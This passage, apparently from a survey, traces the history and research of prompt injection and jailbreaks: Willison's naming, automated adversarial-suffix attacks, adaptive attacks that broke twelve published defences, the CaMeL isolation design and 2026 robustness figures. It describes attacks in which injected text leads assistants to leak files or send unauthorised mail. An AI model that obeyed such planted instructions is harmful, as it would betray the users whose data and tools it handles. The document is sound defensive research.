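Vassilev and colleagues use the terms differently, calling a user's own attack "direct" prompt injection and a third party's "indirect". A third party can also use jailbreak techniques, so the two terms distinguish between attackers more reliably than between methods.

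### A name borrowed from databases

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate text that contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating the text. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection". Willison (2022) explained in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that companies were building products by joining their own instructions to a customer's text and sending the result to GPT-3 as a single string. Within days, strangers had used prompt injection to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot threaten the president.

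Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name, the visitor can include another command in it, such as one to delete a table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately too. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

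As with adversarial examples, the people who made prompt injection famous were not the first to notice it. Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term on 13 May 2022. The company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the analogy with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the NCSC website in December 2025. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data and train the model to respect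 the mark, but the model may still follow an instruction it finds there. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.

### Why the change no longer had to be small

In image research, limiting how much an attacker could change an image kept its correct label the same. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because the developer wants the model to withhold bomb instructions whatever the user types. The attacker also has no original input to stay close to and no reason to disguise the prompt, since nobody else reads it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, therefore did not try to make their attacks inconspicuous or even meaningful.

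Prompt injection may still require some concealment, because a user who sees a strange instruction in an email might stop the assistant from reading it. But the attacker can hide the whole instruction, as spammers did with white text on a white background, instead of making it look innocent. Often nobody looks at the material, because people use assistants to avoid reading everything themselves.

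Without a limit on the attacker's input, researchers lost a convenient way to compare results. They can test two defences for image classifiers under the same limit, such as changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), which later appeared at ICML, that language models have no comparable limit. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the language model or delete parts of it. This would make no sense for an image classifier, because an attacker who could retrain it could simply teach it wrong answers.

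### Aligned models under attack in 2023

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether alignment withstands an attacker who searches for the worst possible input. They first tried two existing automated text attacks on Vicuna, a small open chatbot. The attacks could add up to 30 tokens and succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% on GPT-2, an older model without alignment training.

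The low success rate on Vicuna might have meant that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built tests on GPT-2 that were certain to have a solution. They tried huge numbers of short inputs until they found some that made the model produce an unlikely word, then tested whether each attack could find any input with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of these tests and the other 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Attacks that miss solutions known to exist can't show that a model is safe, so their low success rate on Vicuna was little evidence that it was robust. Biggio and colleagues had run into a similar problem in 2013, when neural networks looked secure because the attack got stuck.

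Some chatbots also accept pictures. Gradients are far more useful for attacking pictures than text, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. Using projected gradient descent, the attack Mądry's group had made standard, Carlini and colleagues made all four models they tried produce abusive language every time. LLaVA needed the smallest changes. The researchers describe it as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by their own averages the changes were only about three to four and a half times smaller.

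They conjectured that a better text attack would work on aligned models too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this the next month. Its authors included Carlini, Nasr and Zico Kolter, who had helped develop randomised smoothing for images. Their automated search used only open models, and it made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The attacks it found also worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers couldn't inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

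Transfer may have been highest for OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Its developers had set out to build a cheap chatbot, but they had also made a good surrogate. Papernot's group had done this deliberately in 2016 by training a model on a target's labels.

Zou and colleagues doubted that defences for language models would fare better than those in computer vision. Companies almost never used the best defences for image classifiers, because these took too much computation, made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and resisted only a narrow class of attacks. The researchers suggested looking for alternatives to repairing a model after it has learned to produce harmful material.

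### Deciding whether an attack has worked

Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Carlini and colleagues avoided making that judgement by checking answers for certain abusive words. One attack counted as successful even though Vicuna, after swearing at the user, said it was joking.

Researchers now usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues list several things that can go wrong:

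- Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless or useless.
- An attack can fool the judge as well as the model.
- A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it catches just the answers the judge would have caught.

Human judges don't fully solve the problem either, because non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some successes are also trivial, as when a user pastes in a harmful text, asks the model to repeat it, and gets a harmful answer but learns nothing new.

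A defence can make a model less useful, and a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. This loss of usefulness is also hard to measure. For an image classifier, researchers report accuracy on unaltered pictures, but a chatbot has no single task on which to measure accuracy.

Success is easier to judge for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, since an assistant either sends the unauthorised email or doesn't. The difficulty is building a realistic test environment. AgentDojo, a widely used test, gives the model simulated tools and records both whether it completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. Adding new tasks takes a lot of work, and a simulated office is still simpler than a real one.

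Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, where progress was already slow. Developers of commercial models also change them without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment from the month before. Rando and colleagues also present opposing views, including the view that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Gilmer and colleagues had more or less asked for this change in 2018, and it causes much of the difficulty that Rando's group describes.

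Even a rule that a model must never explain something is hard to define, because a user can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. This is a problem for the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. On that view, a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and never give that label to a cat.

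A third objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case. They want researchers to state in their papers whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to understand models scientifically. For scientific work, they recommend small, precisely defined problems, like the earlier one of limited pixel changes. This would revive the "toy game" that Goodfellow defended, but everyone would know it was a toy game.

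### Twelve defences tested again

By 2025 researchers had published many defences for language models, and most had tested them against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, chose twelve of these defences and attacked each with a method suited to it. The attacks broke all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero.

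Two of the defences tried to keep a model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting marks off text from different sources and tells the model which to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% with an automated search designed to adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. A third defence added an instruction optimised to guard against jailbreaks, but two automated attacks succeeded against it 98% and 96% of the time.

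The failures of language-model defences repeat those of image defences between 2017 and 2020, and Carlini and Tramèr helped expose both. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. One reason is the lack of good automated attacks on text. Skilled people still regularly beat the programs there, whereas on images a simple program that follows the gradient finds errors far better than a person can. The 2023 attack by Zou's group needed 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to optimise 20 tokens. Lowd and Meek's search typically needed about as many queries to disguise one message from a naive Bayes spam filter.

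A careful test now needs people as well as computers, which is normal in computer security but expensive for anyone publishing a defence. Nasr and colleagues placed no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computation it took to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors shouldn't count as secure. This standard is reasonable for judging claims of near-perfect protection, but less useful for judging a defence that only claims to make attacks more expensive. Such a defence would still matter against an attacker with the spammer's budget, or one restricted to the limited queries that many companies in the practitioner surveys allow.

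### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on attacks, as Lowd and Meek did with disguised spam. They can also train it to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to ignore instructions in a web page. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, three of which used training on adversarial examples.

The best image defences also trained models against attacks, but they used an attack that came close to finding the worst permitted change. Researchers have not agreed on what changes to permit in text, and they know of no attack that comes close to the worst case. A model trained on known attacks may therefore learn to recognise little beyond those attacks.

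Developers have tried to narrow this gap by automating the attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red through self-play to find successful attacks. An attacker that keeps learning tests a model better than a fixed list of attacks does, but it is not guaranteed to find what a determined person would.

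There are also theoretical reasons to expect some failures. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. An attacker still has to find such a prompt, however, and Vassilev and colleagues think testing and training are worthwhile because they can make a successful attack take more effort than many attackers will put in.

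### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and design the rest of the system accordingly. In April 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one with access to tools and one without, and having only the second read untrusted text. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, again including Carlini and Tramèr, developed this idea into a system called CaMeL.

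Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice and email the amount to Ana, the user's accountant. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Ana's address in the contacts and sends her the amount.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program one step at a time.
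3. To extract the amount, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and must return a number.
4. The interpreter labels the number with its source and with who is allowed to see it. Anything calculated from the number inherits the labels.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, it stops or asks the user.

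If the invoice contains an instruction to send the user's private files to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The second model does, but it cannot send anything, and the program contains no step to send the files. The interpreter and the policy provide the protection without relying on a model's judgement, so it works even if the injected instruction fully controls the second model's output. That is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate in a test, provided that the interpreter has no bugs and the policy is right.

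The invoice can still state a false amount, and Ana will receive it. CaMeL controls which actions the system takes and where information goes, but it can't ensure that the documents it processes are accurate. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, text on the page can still distort the summary. CaMeL doesn't address jailbreaks either, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose instructions the planning model is supposed to follow.

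The defense is also less convenient. The extra models take time and computing power, and somebody has to write a policy for every tool. If a policy is too strict, the user will get so many permission requests that they approve them all without reading them. Some tasks also can't be fully planned in advance. If the user says "Do whatever my manager's email asks", a model has to read the email before the plan can be completed, which lets the email influence the plan.

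*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper on using CaMeL in companies, compares it with a sandbox, which confines a program to certain permissions. If a sandbox lets an assistant send email, a fooled model can send secrets in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can block that message because it also checks where the contents came from. But its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and features such as error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security, with plain conditions and limits on loops.

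### Official advice in 2025

Two government bodies favored design over training in 2025, though neither dismissed training. In the American standards institute's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to generative models combining instructions and data in one channel. They group the consequences under availability, integrity and privacy, the three security violations in the Berkeley group's 2011 taxonomy. An injected text might stop an assistant from using its search tool, make it give a false summary, or get it to leak the user's email. They also add a fourth category, misuse, which covers users who get a generative model to help them do harm and was not in the 2011 taxonomy.

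Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no current defence fully protects against prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume a model exposed to malicious text will produce malicious output, and limit the damage by giving different models different permissions or by letting them access untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

David C's article for the NCSC goes further and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that has been tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be confusable. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

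One rule he recommends, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control. This restriction removes much of what makes an email assistant useful. He is sceptical of filters that look for known malicious phrases, because attackers can keep rewording them, and he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He advises companies to log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

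He also expects the attacks to follow the same course as SQL injection if developers ignore the problem. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after most websites had started using databases, and safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins.

### Robustness figures from 2026

AI companies publish system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and in 2026 some of these included detailed figures on prompt injection. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced in July:

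| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark comes from an outside firm, but Anthropic chose to publish it, and its own models do best. Even so, the differences between companies are large enough to suggest that training can make a model considerably harder to attack.

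Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an earlier model on a Gray Swan test of strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others, so neither the single-attempt rate nor the rate over many attempts is enough by itself to describe the model's resistance.

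Results also depend on what the model is doing. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards outside the model reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a programming environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. It also reported that professional testers succeeded much more often against the model in a web browser.

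Anthropic then reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The improvement is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the problem is solved. Even if they were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, with 95% confidence, and real attackers don't choose at random. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

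In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, updated on 3 August, direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic. If Sol was trained against GPT-Red, the first figure would mainly show that the training worked against that attacker, just as the 2014 network did best against the attack it had been trained on. OpenAI claims that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol.

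The probability that a real company will suffer a break-in depends not only on these percentages but also on how many people try and what the assistant can do. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who sent the same malicious email to 100,000 assistants would succeed about 200 times. Spammers have long made money from similarly low response rates. The harm from each success would depend on whether the assistant could only summarise the email or could also access the user's bank account.
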